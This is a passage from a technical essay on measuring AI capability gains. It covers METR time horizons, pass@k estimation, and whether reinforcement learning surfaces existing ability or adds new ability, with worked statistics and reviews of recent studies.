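The essay uses this to show that hours can't be equal units of capability either. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that update would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Doublings are also unequal. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from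 three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

These are good reasons not to treat the horizon as a measure of intelligence, but it can still describe what a model can do on tasks like METR's. Its precision is limited by the available tasks. In May 2026 METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. METR also declines to publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more short tasks and would be very sensitive to broken tasks.

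The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%, and that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The estimated time for horizons to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that doubles every task's estimated length also doubles every model's horizon but doesn't change the ratios between horizons, so a comparison of two models on the same tasks is more reliable than either horizon. Changing the tasks could also shift the horizons, but when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks, most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals.

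METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one new task, models designed tests of AI for METR's researchers to judge, and the researchers found none of the tests useful. A long horizon on programming tasks is therefore weak evidence about work that depends on judgment.

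Converting one scale into another adds the uncertainty of both. When Epoch AI launched its index, five index points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. By that rule, B's two-point gain on the benchmark would correspond to a horizon about 9% longer if the benchmark had ARC-AGI's slope and 25% longer if it had WeirdML's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from the index in this way with figures that OpenAI and Google had published for their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Some of that gap must come from the tasks, because internal research is messier than METR's self-contained problems, but anyone converting a benchmark gain into hours of real work faces the same difference.

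## Sampling the earlier model many times

A gain of any size can come from problems that the earlier model already solved some of the time. If model A has a 30% chance of solving a problem, it will fail in most single runs, and a model B that solves the problem 90% of the time will seem to have learned something new. Further training has surfaced a capability if the earlier model could already show it with the right prompt or enough attempts. Otherwise, training has added it.

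The main way to tell these apart is to give the earlier model many attempts at the problems that only the later one solved. This takes no training and little computation. After the audit removed faulty questions, there were 22 problems that B solved and A did not. Giving A 64 attempts at each means generating 1,408 answers, fewer than in three runs of the 500-question benchmark.

### Calculating pass@k

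Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from a sample. The standard method comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. The model makes n attempts, of which c are correct. Now imagine picking k of those n attempts at random. There are C(n, k) ways to pick them, and C(n − c, k) of those ways include only wrong answers. The chance of picking at least one correct answer is therefore:

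pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Suppose A gets 3 of 64 attempts right. For k = 1, the formula gives 3/64, or 4.7%, which is ordinary accuracy. For k = 16, a pick of 16 attempts fails only if all three correct attempts are among the 48 left out. The chance of that is (48 × 47 × 46)/(64 × 63 × 62), or 0.415, so pass@16 is about 58%.

Putting 3/64 in place of p in the first formula gives only 54%, and Chen and colleagues show that such estimates are too low on average. A sample that understates p raises the estimated chance of failure by more than one that overstates p by the same amount lowers it. Picking subsets avoids this bias, because any k of n independent attempts are themselves k independent attempts.

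A benchmark's pass@k is the average of its questions' pass@k values, and it can differ between models that have the same accuracy. Suppose two models both score 50%. One always solves the same half of the questions and never solves the rest, so its pass@64 is still 50%. The other has a 50% chance of solving any question on each attempt, so its pass@64 is practically 100%.

Two models' pass@k curves can also cross as k grows. Suppose an earlier model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while a later one has a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 54%, but pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 60%. The later model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can't solve 40% of the problems that the earlier model could solve with repeated attempts.

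### Evidence that reinforcement learning mostly surfaces ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found curves that cross this way. They compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B on six benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples.

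The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, one trained model led by nearly 30 points at one attempt but fell behind as the number of attempts grew.

Results on individual problems fit the averages. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a range of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the starting model never did, and never solved four that the starting model did.

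Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it at several stages. Omni-MATH is a set of competition problems, and the test portion has 821:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
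| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled accuracy on both tests and left pass@256 almost unchanged. Later steps added little accuracy and lowered pass@256 on Omni-MATH by 4.4 points. The pass@1 columns alone don't show this decline, which is a good reason to report both metrics, as *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends.

The paper's summary that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones is a little too strong. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models still scored 0.2 to 1.2 points higher than the starting model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts. On Omni-MATH, three were slightly ahead and three behind. These figures support the claim that the training added little, but not that it always reduces what a model can solve. MATH-500 is also a poor test of what a Qwen model can work out, since Qwen2.5 models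 had probably seen many of its questions.

One possible explanation is that training makes a model's answers more alike, so extra attempts add less. To test this, the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so loss of variety is only part of the explanation.

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, gave the opposite result. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model at every number of attempts. This is also a check on the method, because if large values of k always favoured base models, the distilled model should have fallen behind too.

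Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, applied the test only to the problems that training had fixed. They found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, and got right after reinforcement learning. Then they gave the untrained model 64 attempts at each:

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
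|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The untrained model solved all 29 problems. It needed only a few attempts for most of them, because its average chance of success on a single attempt was almost one in four. One wrong answer on each had made the problems look much harder for the model than they were.

Longer training gave a modest improvement in an experiment that seems to have used a different model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. After 2,000 more steps, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 40.8% under a strict scorer that required the answer in a set format, and from 30.0% to 40.8% under a lenient scorer that accepted any format. Du and colleagues call the smaller rise a genuine gain in reasoning. The percentages are consistent with a test of 120 questions, on which that rise would be 13 questions, with an unpaired z-score of about 1.8.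 The experiment measured accuracy rather than pass@k, so the earlier model might also have solved those 13 questions with more attempts.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

More attempts also give a model more chances to be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right on each attempt. Over 1,024 attempts, its chance of being right at least once would be 64% (1 − 0.999^1024). The problem is much worse on multiple-choice tests, where four random guesses among four options include the right answer 68% of the time. *INFUSER* (2026), which introduces a training method for reasoning, leaves multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison for this reason.

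Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions. They first removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because the model could sometimes answer them correctly without written reasoning. Among the hardest remaining problems, they found at least one sound solution by the base model for five of the six they could judge, and by the trained model for four of six. On GSM8K, the counts were 24 of 25 for the base model and 23 of 25 for the trained model. Luck therefore doesn't explain the base model's success, at least on these problems.

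But it can be hard to judge whether a solution is sound. The paper prints one base-model solution as an example of correct reasoning. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model's method is right, but it writes 1,924 for a sum that is really 2,024, and later 805 for one that is 905. Both figures are 100 too low, and the model subtracts one from the other, so the errors cancel and it reaches the correct answer, 73.

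The same solution is relevant to what B's developer claims. Earlier in the solution, the base model gets a negative number of residents, writes that this must be an error and starts again. This shows that a model can flag its own result as wrong before any reinforcement learning, but not how often this happens, because the researchers picked the solution by hand from 2,048 attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, meant to capture correct reasoning as well as correct answers, and conclude that RLVR does promote correct reasoning. This measure is better in principle, because an attempt that reaches the right answer by luck should get no credit. But nobody can read tens of thousands of solutions, so an evaluator would probably need another model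 to judge them, and that model would make mistakes too. A judge could reasonably accept or reject the solution with two cancelling errors.

### Why the number of attempts has to be part of the claim

A language model gives almost every next token a nonzero probability, unless the settings exclude improbable tokens. With enough attempts, it could therefore produce almost any text, including a correct proof of a theorem far beyond its ability. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that when k is very large, pass@k measures only the share of problems the model has a nonzero chance of solving.

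"A could already do it" therefore means little unless we know how many attempts A had. A usable version is "A solves this problem within 64 attempts, at temperature 0.6, with up to 16,000 tokens each". A different limit might well lead to a different verdict, and both verdicts would be correct.

A sensible limit on the number of attempts depends on how the model will be used. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can run 64 attempts and keep one that passes, but someone who can't recognise the correct answer gains almost nothing from a model that is right once in 64 attempts. For that person, training that raises the rate to 80% makes a real difference, even though it only made an existing ability more reliable.

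*Beyond Pass@k* suggests reporting the share of problems that a model solves in at least a given fraction of attempts. In the earlier example of crossing curves, this share rises from 0% to 60% if the model must solve a problem in at least half of its attempts, but falls from 100% to 60% if one in twenty is enough. Together, these two comparisons describe the change much better than pass@64 does.

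On long tasks, the line between surfacing an existing ability and adding a new one can become arbitrary. If training raises a model's success rate per step from 80% to 99%, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from about one in five billion to 37%. By any practical limit on the number of samples, training has added the ability to do the task, even though the earlier model could usually do each step. An evaluator can investigate such a case by starting the earlier model partway through a correct solution and measuring how often it gets the next step right.

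### What no success in 64 attempts means

If A never solves a problem in 64 attempts, its true success rate could still be above zero. The highest rate that is reasonably compatible with this result is the p for which 64 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^64 = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/64), or 4.6%. More attempts lower this limit, but they also let more lucky guesses through:

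| Attempts | Highest plausible success rate after no success | Chance that uniform guessing hits an AIME answer |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 6% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 1,024 | 0.3% | 64% |

Going from 64 to 1,024 attempts is worthwhile for short numerical answers only if someone will check the reasoning, because the model can reach a correct answer by guessing. Guessing is a much smaller concern for programs with thorough tests.

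These limits also apply to claims that a trained model can solve problems its base model can't. A base model with a true success rate of 1 in 256 on a problem has a 37% chance of failing 256 times in a row. It might then solve the problem in a second set of 256 attempts, without further training.

### Training that seems to add ability

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why ordinary RLVR rarely extends a model's abilities beyond those of the base model. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training reinforces those that did better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With groups of eight, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time yields at least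 one success in about 8% of groups, while a problem it solves once in 10,000 attempts yields one in fewer than one group in a thousand.

Their method tries to get around this. Before each of three rounds of training, the model makes up to 256 attempts at every training problem, and the researchers use the results to sort the problems by difficulty. They then fine-tune the model on 20 to 43 solutions that a teacher model wrote for problems near or just beyond the trained model's limit. After that, they train it with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

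Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each test problem once for each model, the starting models left 538 of 2,800 unsolved after 256 attempts. The trained models solved 226 of those and failed on 38 that the starting models had solved. Chance alone would have made those two numbers about equal, so the improvement is probably real.

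It is less clear that reinforcement learning caused the gain. The teacher's solutions are a small amount of distillation, and the paper has no comparison model that got those solutions without the reinforcement learning. Some starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a starting model already trained for reasoning, scores 0.0% on AIME 2024, but Hochlehnert's group measured 28.7% for a related model less than a fifth of its size. If a token limit was cutting off its answers, training that made them shorter would raise pass@256 without adding any ability.

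Longer training may also extend what a model can solve. Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and others, as finding this for reinforcement learning that is carefully controlled. That agrees with the improvement Du's group saw after 2,000 extra steps, but not with the Omni-MATH results, where pass@256 fell as training went on, so length alone evidently doesn't determine the outcome. The kind of task matters too. In *INFUSER*, the trained version of Qwen3-8B-Base stayed above its base model up to 128 attempts on four mathematics tests, but on BBEH, a test of general reasoning, the two models' curves crossed at four attempts.

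The case for added ability may be stronger for agents, because tools can give an agent information that no amount of guessing would. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore vary both the number of attempts and the number of searches allowed per attempt. Their "bridge" questions, such as one asking the nationality of a certain film's director, need two searches, the second of which depends on the result of the first. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the untrained agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, solved 3 with no searches allowed, 67 with one and 76 with two.

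The researchers trained one copy of the agent by reinforcement learning and another by supervised fine-tuning on model solutions, using the same 200 search questions for both. The table shows how many of 100 questions each agent solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five searches per attempt on the two search tasks:

| Questions | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
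|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 77 | 81 (5 gained, 1 lost) | 73 (3 gained, 7 lost) |
| Comparison, with two independent searches | 82 | 86 (5 gained, 1 lost) | 85 (5 gained, 2 lost) |
| Mathematics, without search | 84 | 84 (3 gained, 3 lost) | 89 (5 gained, none lost) |

On the bridge questions, the agent trained by reinforcement learning did slightly worse than the untrained one when each had a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%), but did better from about four attempts onward. This is the reverse of what Yue's group found, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do.

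The mathematics results are a reason for more caution. Neither training set contained any mathematics, yet the supervised agent gained five mathematics questions and lost one (p = 0.22 on the sign test), while the other agent gained three and lost three. Changes of this size evidently happen without relevant training. The study also trained only one agent by each method, and a copy saved 150 steps before the end of the reinforcement learning solved 78 bridge questions, one more than the untrained agent.

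The difference between the two trained agents is more convincing. On bridge questions, the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine that the supervised agent did not, and missed only one that the supervised agent solved (p ≈ 0.02). Supervised training also made the agent's searches much less varied, with about 15 different search sequences per question in 64 attempts instead of 40. Training on solutions from another source therefore doesn't always add ability, although training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions did. Here there were only 200 solutions, and they followed a fixed template.

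Yue's group had suggested that starting from a distilled model or interacting with tools might get a model past its old limit, so these results don't flatly contradict its paper. On present evidence, short RLVR on problems with a single checkable answer mostly brings out ability the model already has. Training is more likely to add ability when it brings in something the model would hardly ever produce alone. All of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters. They are weak evidence about much longer training of much larger models, so a developer who claims an added capability still has to test its own earlier and later models.

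### The 22 questions that B won

Suppose B's developer gives A 64 attempts at each of B's 22 sound wins, and the questions require worked-out answers that are hard to guess. A solves 19 of them at least once. For those 19, the claim that B can do something A could not is false when A is allowed 64 attempts. B may still solve them much more reliably, possibly by checking its work.

The list of 22 doesn't show even greater reliability, because the developer chose those questions by looking at one run of each model. A may have a good chance of answering some of them correctly and have been unlucky in that run. The necessary control is a second run of A on the same questions, since two runs of the same model differ only by chance.

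If four-fifths of the paired variance is prediction noise, as assumed earlier, two runs of A should differ on about 30 of the 460 sound questions, since A and B differ on 38. The second run would answer about 15 questions correctly that the first run missed, and miss about 15 that the first answered correctly, without any further training. B won 22 questions and lost 16, which leaves about seven wins and one loss to attribute to the training.

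The developer should also sample A on the 42 sound questions that both models missed. If A solves 30 of them within 64 attempts, solving 19 of the 22 is unremarkable, because A can solve most of the questions it misses when given more attempts. If A solves only five, B's gains are concentrated on questions that A was already close to solving, as expected from surfacing. The developer should also give B 64 attempts at the 16 questions it lost, to check whether it can still solve them after the training.

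A never solved the three remaining questions. Its success rate on each could still be as high as 4.6%, and B's single correct answer to each could have been luck. The developer therefore needs to give B 64 new attempts at each of these as well. If A has no successes on a question, B would need at least six for the difference to be significant, or ten with a Bonferroni correction for testing 22 questions. The developer picked these three because A had failed on them, so A should get a fresh set of attempts too.

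If B then solves all three problems nearly every time and A still solves none, those problems are good candidates for added capability. They would account for only 0.7 percentage points on the 460 questions. The next step would be to read B's solutions, because three problems solved with the same technique would be much better evidence of a new ability than three with nothing in common.

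## Reproducing the gain without further training, and training where the past is known

Giving model A 64 attempts at a question leaves the prompt unchanged. A may have an ability that its usual prompt and settings bring out so rarely that even thousands of attempts would miss it. An evaluator can therefore try to reproduce B's gain in A by changing the prompt, adding worked examples or sampling its answers differently. Researchers can also train small models from scratch on data they made themselves, so that they know exactly what a model was trained on before reinforcement learning began.

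If a prompt lets model A match model B, then A already had the ability. But failing to find such a prompt doesn't prove that A lacked it, because the evaluator may have missed one that works.

The help must also not contain the solution. A single instruction used for every question can't contain the answer to any of them. A worked example is less clear-cut, because it may show only the format of an answer or may teach a method that the model then copies. If something more capable chooses the help separately for each question, we learn very little about what the model could do alone.

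### One opening word, and 4% of the choices

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried several kinds of help on one model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They first trained a copy of it with RLVR on mathematics problems. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 answers to each, this training raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then went back to the base model, changed how it generated its answers, and worked out how much of the 9.3-point gain each change recovered:

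| How the base model generates its answers | Accuracy | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| As usual | 10.0% | 0% |
| Starts with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Starts with "Alright, I" | 11.6% | 17% |
| Starts with "Alright" and uses its own top token wherever the two models' top tokens differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Uses the trained model's top token wherever the two differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Writes "Wait" at places set by a fixed rule | 4.5% | Accuracy fell |

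The trained model consistently opens with "Alright, I have this problem...", while the base model opens in many different ways. Making the base model start with "Alright" recovered about a third of the gain. The word contains no mathematics and was the same for all 120 problems, so the extra correct answers must have come from something the base model could already do. Perhaps text that begins this way in the base model's training data tends to continue with a careful solution.

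The 35% is a rough figure. Adding the next word of the trained model's usual opening halved it, and the base model's score varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% across runs.

The researchers recovered 90.5% of the gain (95% interval 77% to 109%) by giving both models the text so far at every step. The base model sampled the next token as usual unless the two models' most probable tokens differed, in which case the researchers used the trained model's token. The models differed at about 4% of tokens.

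The trained model supplied the tokens that made the difference, and it chose each one after reading that particular solution, so this doesn't mean that the base model already had nine-tenths of the ability. Similarly, a chess beginner would win many more games if a grandmaster chose one of every 25 moves, but that wouldn't mean the beginner was already a strong player.

Four per cent is also a large number of choices. The combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, nearly twice the length of the base model's own, so the trained model made roughly 250 choices in each, and every choice changed the text that the base model had to continue. Many of these choices probably made no difference, since three-quarters of those in a sample of successful answers only changed ordinary wording. But using the base model's own top tokens at such places gave considerably worse results, so some of the trained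 model's choices clearly mattered.

The experiment is good evidence that the gain lies in a limited number of token choices. Zhang and Lu's group adds that it doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning creates solutions that the base model could not have reached.

The "Wait" result is relevant to claims like the one about B. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, sometimes just before it checks a result, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. But forcing the word on the base model more than halved its accuracy. In another version of the experiment, all 282 answers with six or more forced "Wait"s were wrong. The rules inserted the word whether or not anything needed checking, so part of what the trained model learned may be when to stop and check.

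### Power sampling

If reinforcement learning mainly raises the probability of answers the model was already likely to give, a sampling method that does the same should produce a similar gain without further training. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using a method called power sampling.

A model gives every possible answer a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Power sampling raises the probability of each whole answer to a power, four in most of the experiments, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With a power of four, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

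Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it works on one token at a time, which can lead to a different choice. Suppose a model can write only three answers: AB with a probability of 40%, BA with 30% and BB with 30%. The chance of each first token is then:

| First token | Ordinary sampling | Temperature of 1/4 | Power of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 16% | 61% |
| B | 60% | 84% | 39% |

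A low temperature favours B, the more likely first token, while power sampling favours A because A leads to the most likely complete answer. In a mathematics problem, this could mean avoiding a likely first step that leads to poor solutions.

There are too many possible answers to list, so the method has to approximate. Without using an answer key, it writes a draft, picks a random point, rewrites everything after that point, and then keeps or discards the new version depending largely on how probable each version is under the model. It repeats this ten times for each block of text and needs about nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer.

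On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after reinforcement learning. Power sampling therefore recovered 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning. But lowering the temperature alone raised the score to 69.0%, which recovered 67% of the gain. Compared with low-temperature sampling, reinforcement learning added 9.5 points and power sampling added 5.8. Qwen2.5 models had probably seen many MATH-500 questions in training, and methods that favour likely text, such as power sampling, may be especially good at retrieving memorised solutions.

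The method did much worse in later tests. When Zhang and Lu's group applied it to three newer pairs of models, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain on MATH-500. On the 120 AIME problems, the group's figures for Qwen3-4B-Base work out at 10.9% with power sampling, 9.9% with ordinary sampling and 11.7% when the model always took its most probable token. A simple change of temperature would therefore recover at least as much as power sampling did. Across the AIME tests, the share of answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12% to 22%, so the method seems to work less well on long solutions.

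Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that existing samplers don't get close to their target distribution with a realistic amount of computation. A much simpler procedure, which writes several answers in parallel and periodically copies the most probable unfinished ones, gave largely the same gains. The researchers then trained a model to match the target distribution far more closely. This gave noisy gains, and only for certain models and tasks.

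Favouring likely answers can also make a confident mistake more likely. Suppose three different correct solutions have a probability of 20% each and one wrong solution has 30%. The right answer starts out twice as likely as the wrong one, but raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling gives the wrong one a probability of about 63%. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) measured the effect on majority voting, in which a model answers several times and its most frequent answer counts. Power sampling made the results worse in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points.

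Power sampling is still decent evidence that much of the MATH-500 gain came from ability the model already had. Its failure on AIME is weaker evidence that the gain there involved something more, since a better sampler might reproduce it.

### Small models with a known past

Someone who can't get a Qwen model to show a skill by prompting it still doesn't know what its training data contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed this uncertainty by generating all the training data themselves. They used arithmetic word problems, on subjects such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, and a program set the number of operations each required. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with two to ten operations.

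They then applied reinforcement learning, using problems from one of four difficulty ranges, and gave the models up to 128 attempts at each test problem. A solution counted only if every step and the answer were right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

On problems with two to ten operations, reinforcement learning made single attempts more accurate but never increased the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. On longer problems, it could improve both. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved some problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost none with 15 to 20. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised the share solved within 128 attempts in both ranges, and the largest such gain in the experiments was 42 points.

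The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning adds ability when two conditions hold:

1. Pre-training has not already covered the task heavily, so there is room to improve.
2. The training problems are at the edge of what the model can do, meaning that it usually fails them but succeeds in some of its attempts.

The first condition is partly true by definition, because a model that already solves nearly everything within 128 attempts can't improve on that measure. The gain on problems with 15 to 20 operations is more informative, because the model had hardly ever solved such problems and improved on them after training only on shorter ones.

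These conditions may explain why Yue's group found so little added ability. It tested mathematics and programming, which pre-training covers heavily.

A further experiment varied how much of the pre-training data used a second kind of story. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the model's skills over to these stories when they made up none or 0.1% of the data, but succeeded at 1%, even on problems with 20 operations. However, 1% of the 10 billion tokens is about 100 million, which is a lot of training data for such a small model.

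*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports a similar result for a model that had learned only rules for rewriting strings of symbols. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that it had rarely solved before, even when given many more attempts. These experiments show that reinforcement learning can add ability. They are much weaker evidence of how often it does so in commercial models, which are far larger and trained on far more varied text.

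### Combining skills that the model already has

Researchers can get some of the same control with an ordinary model by teaching it skills they have invented. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 25 functions that change a string of letters, each under a meaningless name such as "func_16". One removes adjacent repeated letters and another reverses the string, so applying both to "hello" gives "oleh". The model first learned each function separately. It then trained by reinforcement learning on problems that combined two functions, receiving rewards for correct answers without seeing the functions' definitions.

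The researchers tested the model on functions it had not practised combining. Although it had trained on chains of at most two functions, its accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Accuracy on chains of three or more stayed near zero both after reinforcement learning on single functions and after fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to two-function problems.

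With chains of five, the trained model's lead over the earlier one grew from 4 points with a single attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. If training had only made existing solutions more frequent, the lead should have shrunk with more attempts. Before the training, more than half of the model's failures on chains of three came from ignoring the combination. Afterwards, most came from following the chain but getting an individual function wrong.

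Part of this gain may have another explanation. The model had just been trained on about 116,000 examples with only one function in each, which may have taught it to respond as if there were only ever one. Llama had surely been trained on nested functions before that, so reinforcement learning may have partly restored an ability that the first stage had suppressed.

Other experiments with the same kind of design disagree:

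| Source and task | Reinforcement learning without combined examples first | With combined examples first |
|---|---|---|
| *Select and Improve* (2026): chains of algebra problems | No improvement | Large improvement on longer chains |
| Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*: programs that transform grids | 0% on two-step programs | 2.1 points more within 64 attempts, nothing more within 256 |
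| *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026): chains of four string functions | Below 3% | About 50% to 61% |

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to reward. Yuan and colleagues discarded any training problem on which all 16 attempts failed, so their model must have solved some two-function problems early on.

Results in mathematics are similar. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two skills separately often scored above 69% on each but rarely solved problems that needed both. Training on the combinations is probably a better use of effort, since *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that it also improves the individual skills.

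In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) did get models to solve longer chains by training them on single steps. They invented four systems of algebra, one based on the rotors of an Enigma cipher machine, and trained models only on single operations. Of the test problems with two to five operations that a model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained model solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%.

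Their explanation is that gains on single steps compound over a chain. For instance, raising the success rate per step from 30% to 70% raises the rate for a chain of five from 0.24% to 17%. The models' success rates on whole problems followed the product of their success rates on the steps fairly closely. Chaining may have been easier here than in Yuan's experiment because each problem repeated one familiar kind of operation, and the model only had to work through the expression.

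### Whether a new combination counts as a new ability

Yuan and colleagues count a strategy that systematically combines existing abilities as a new skill if it solves previously unsolvable problems. This fits how people talk about human skills, since a child who can multiply and subtract still has to learn long division. Wang and Li's group reaches the same conclusion with a different argument, that a model lacks an ability if it fails on every attempt, however many it gets, even if it is fairly good at each step.

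The argument against calling this a new capability is that the earlier model could already do each step. A short program could give it one step at a time, pass each result to the next step, and complete the whole task without further training. Even if the earlier model failed every recorded attempt at the whole task, it may succeed given more attempts. In the five-step example, the model with a 0.24% success rate would probably fail 128 times in a row but succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts.

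Much of this disagreement is about the word "new", and the better answer depends on what someone wants to know. If they want to know what training did to the model, a combination should count as added if the earlier model couldn't produce it within a stated number of attempts under any general prompt the evaluator tried. The short program doesn't change this, because it supplies the plan, much as the trained Qwen model supplied tokens. But results obtained with the program do count towards what people could already do with the earlier model, because anyone could have written it.

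### Telling model A to check its work

Suppose an evaluator adds an instruction to A's prompt to check each answer and correct any mistake before finishing. A now answers 407 of the 500 questions correctly instead of 400. It appears to have recovered seven of B's ten extra correct answers, or 70% of the gain.

That figure is almost meaningless. The standard error of B's lead over A was 1.4 points, or seven questions. If the comparison between A with and without the instruction is about as noisy, the instruction's gain of seven questions is one standard error from zero, with a 95% interval from seven fewer correct answers to 21 more. The instruction may have had no effect, or a larger one than B's training. B's remaining lead of three questions is even smaller than the instruction's gain.

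Ten answers per question would cut the standard error to about four questions. The evaluator should also give B the instruction. If B stays near 410 while A reliably reaches 407, B has probably learned to do without the instruction roughly what A does with it. If B rises by as much as A did, its training probably supplied something that the instruction doesn't.

A third run should give A an instruction of similar length that has nothing to do with checking. Even meaningless Latin raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so a higher score after a request to check does not prove that A checked anything. An evaluator who tries 20 wordings and keeps the best should test it on new questions.

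The three questions that A failed in all 64 attempts are worth trying separately with the new instruction, because they are the only ones so far that might show added ability. If A can now solve them, no such questions remain.

### Why it matters whether an ability was surfaced or added

An ability that training only brought out can be as useful, and as dangerous, as one that training added. But anyone with access to the earlier model could already have used it with a better prompt or enough attempts.

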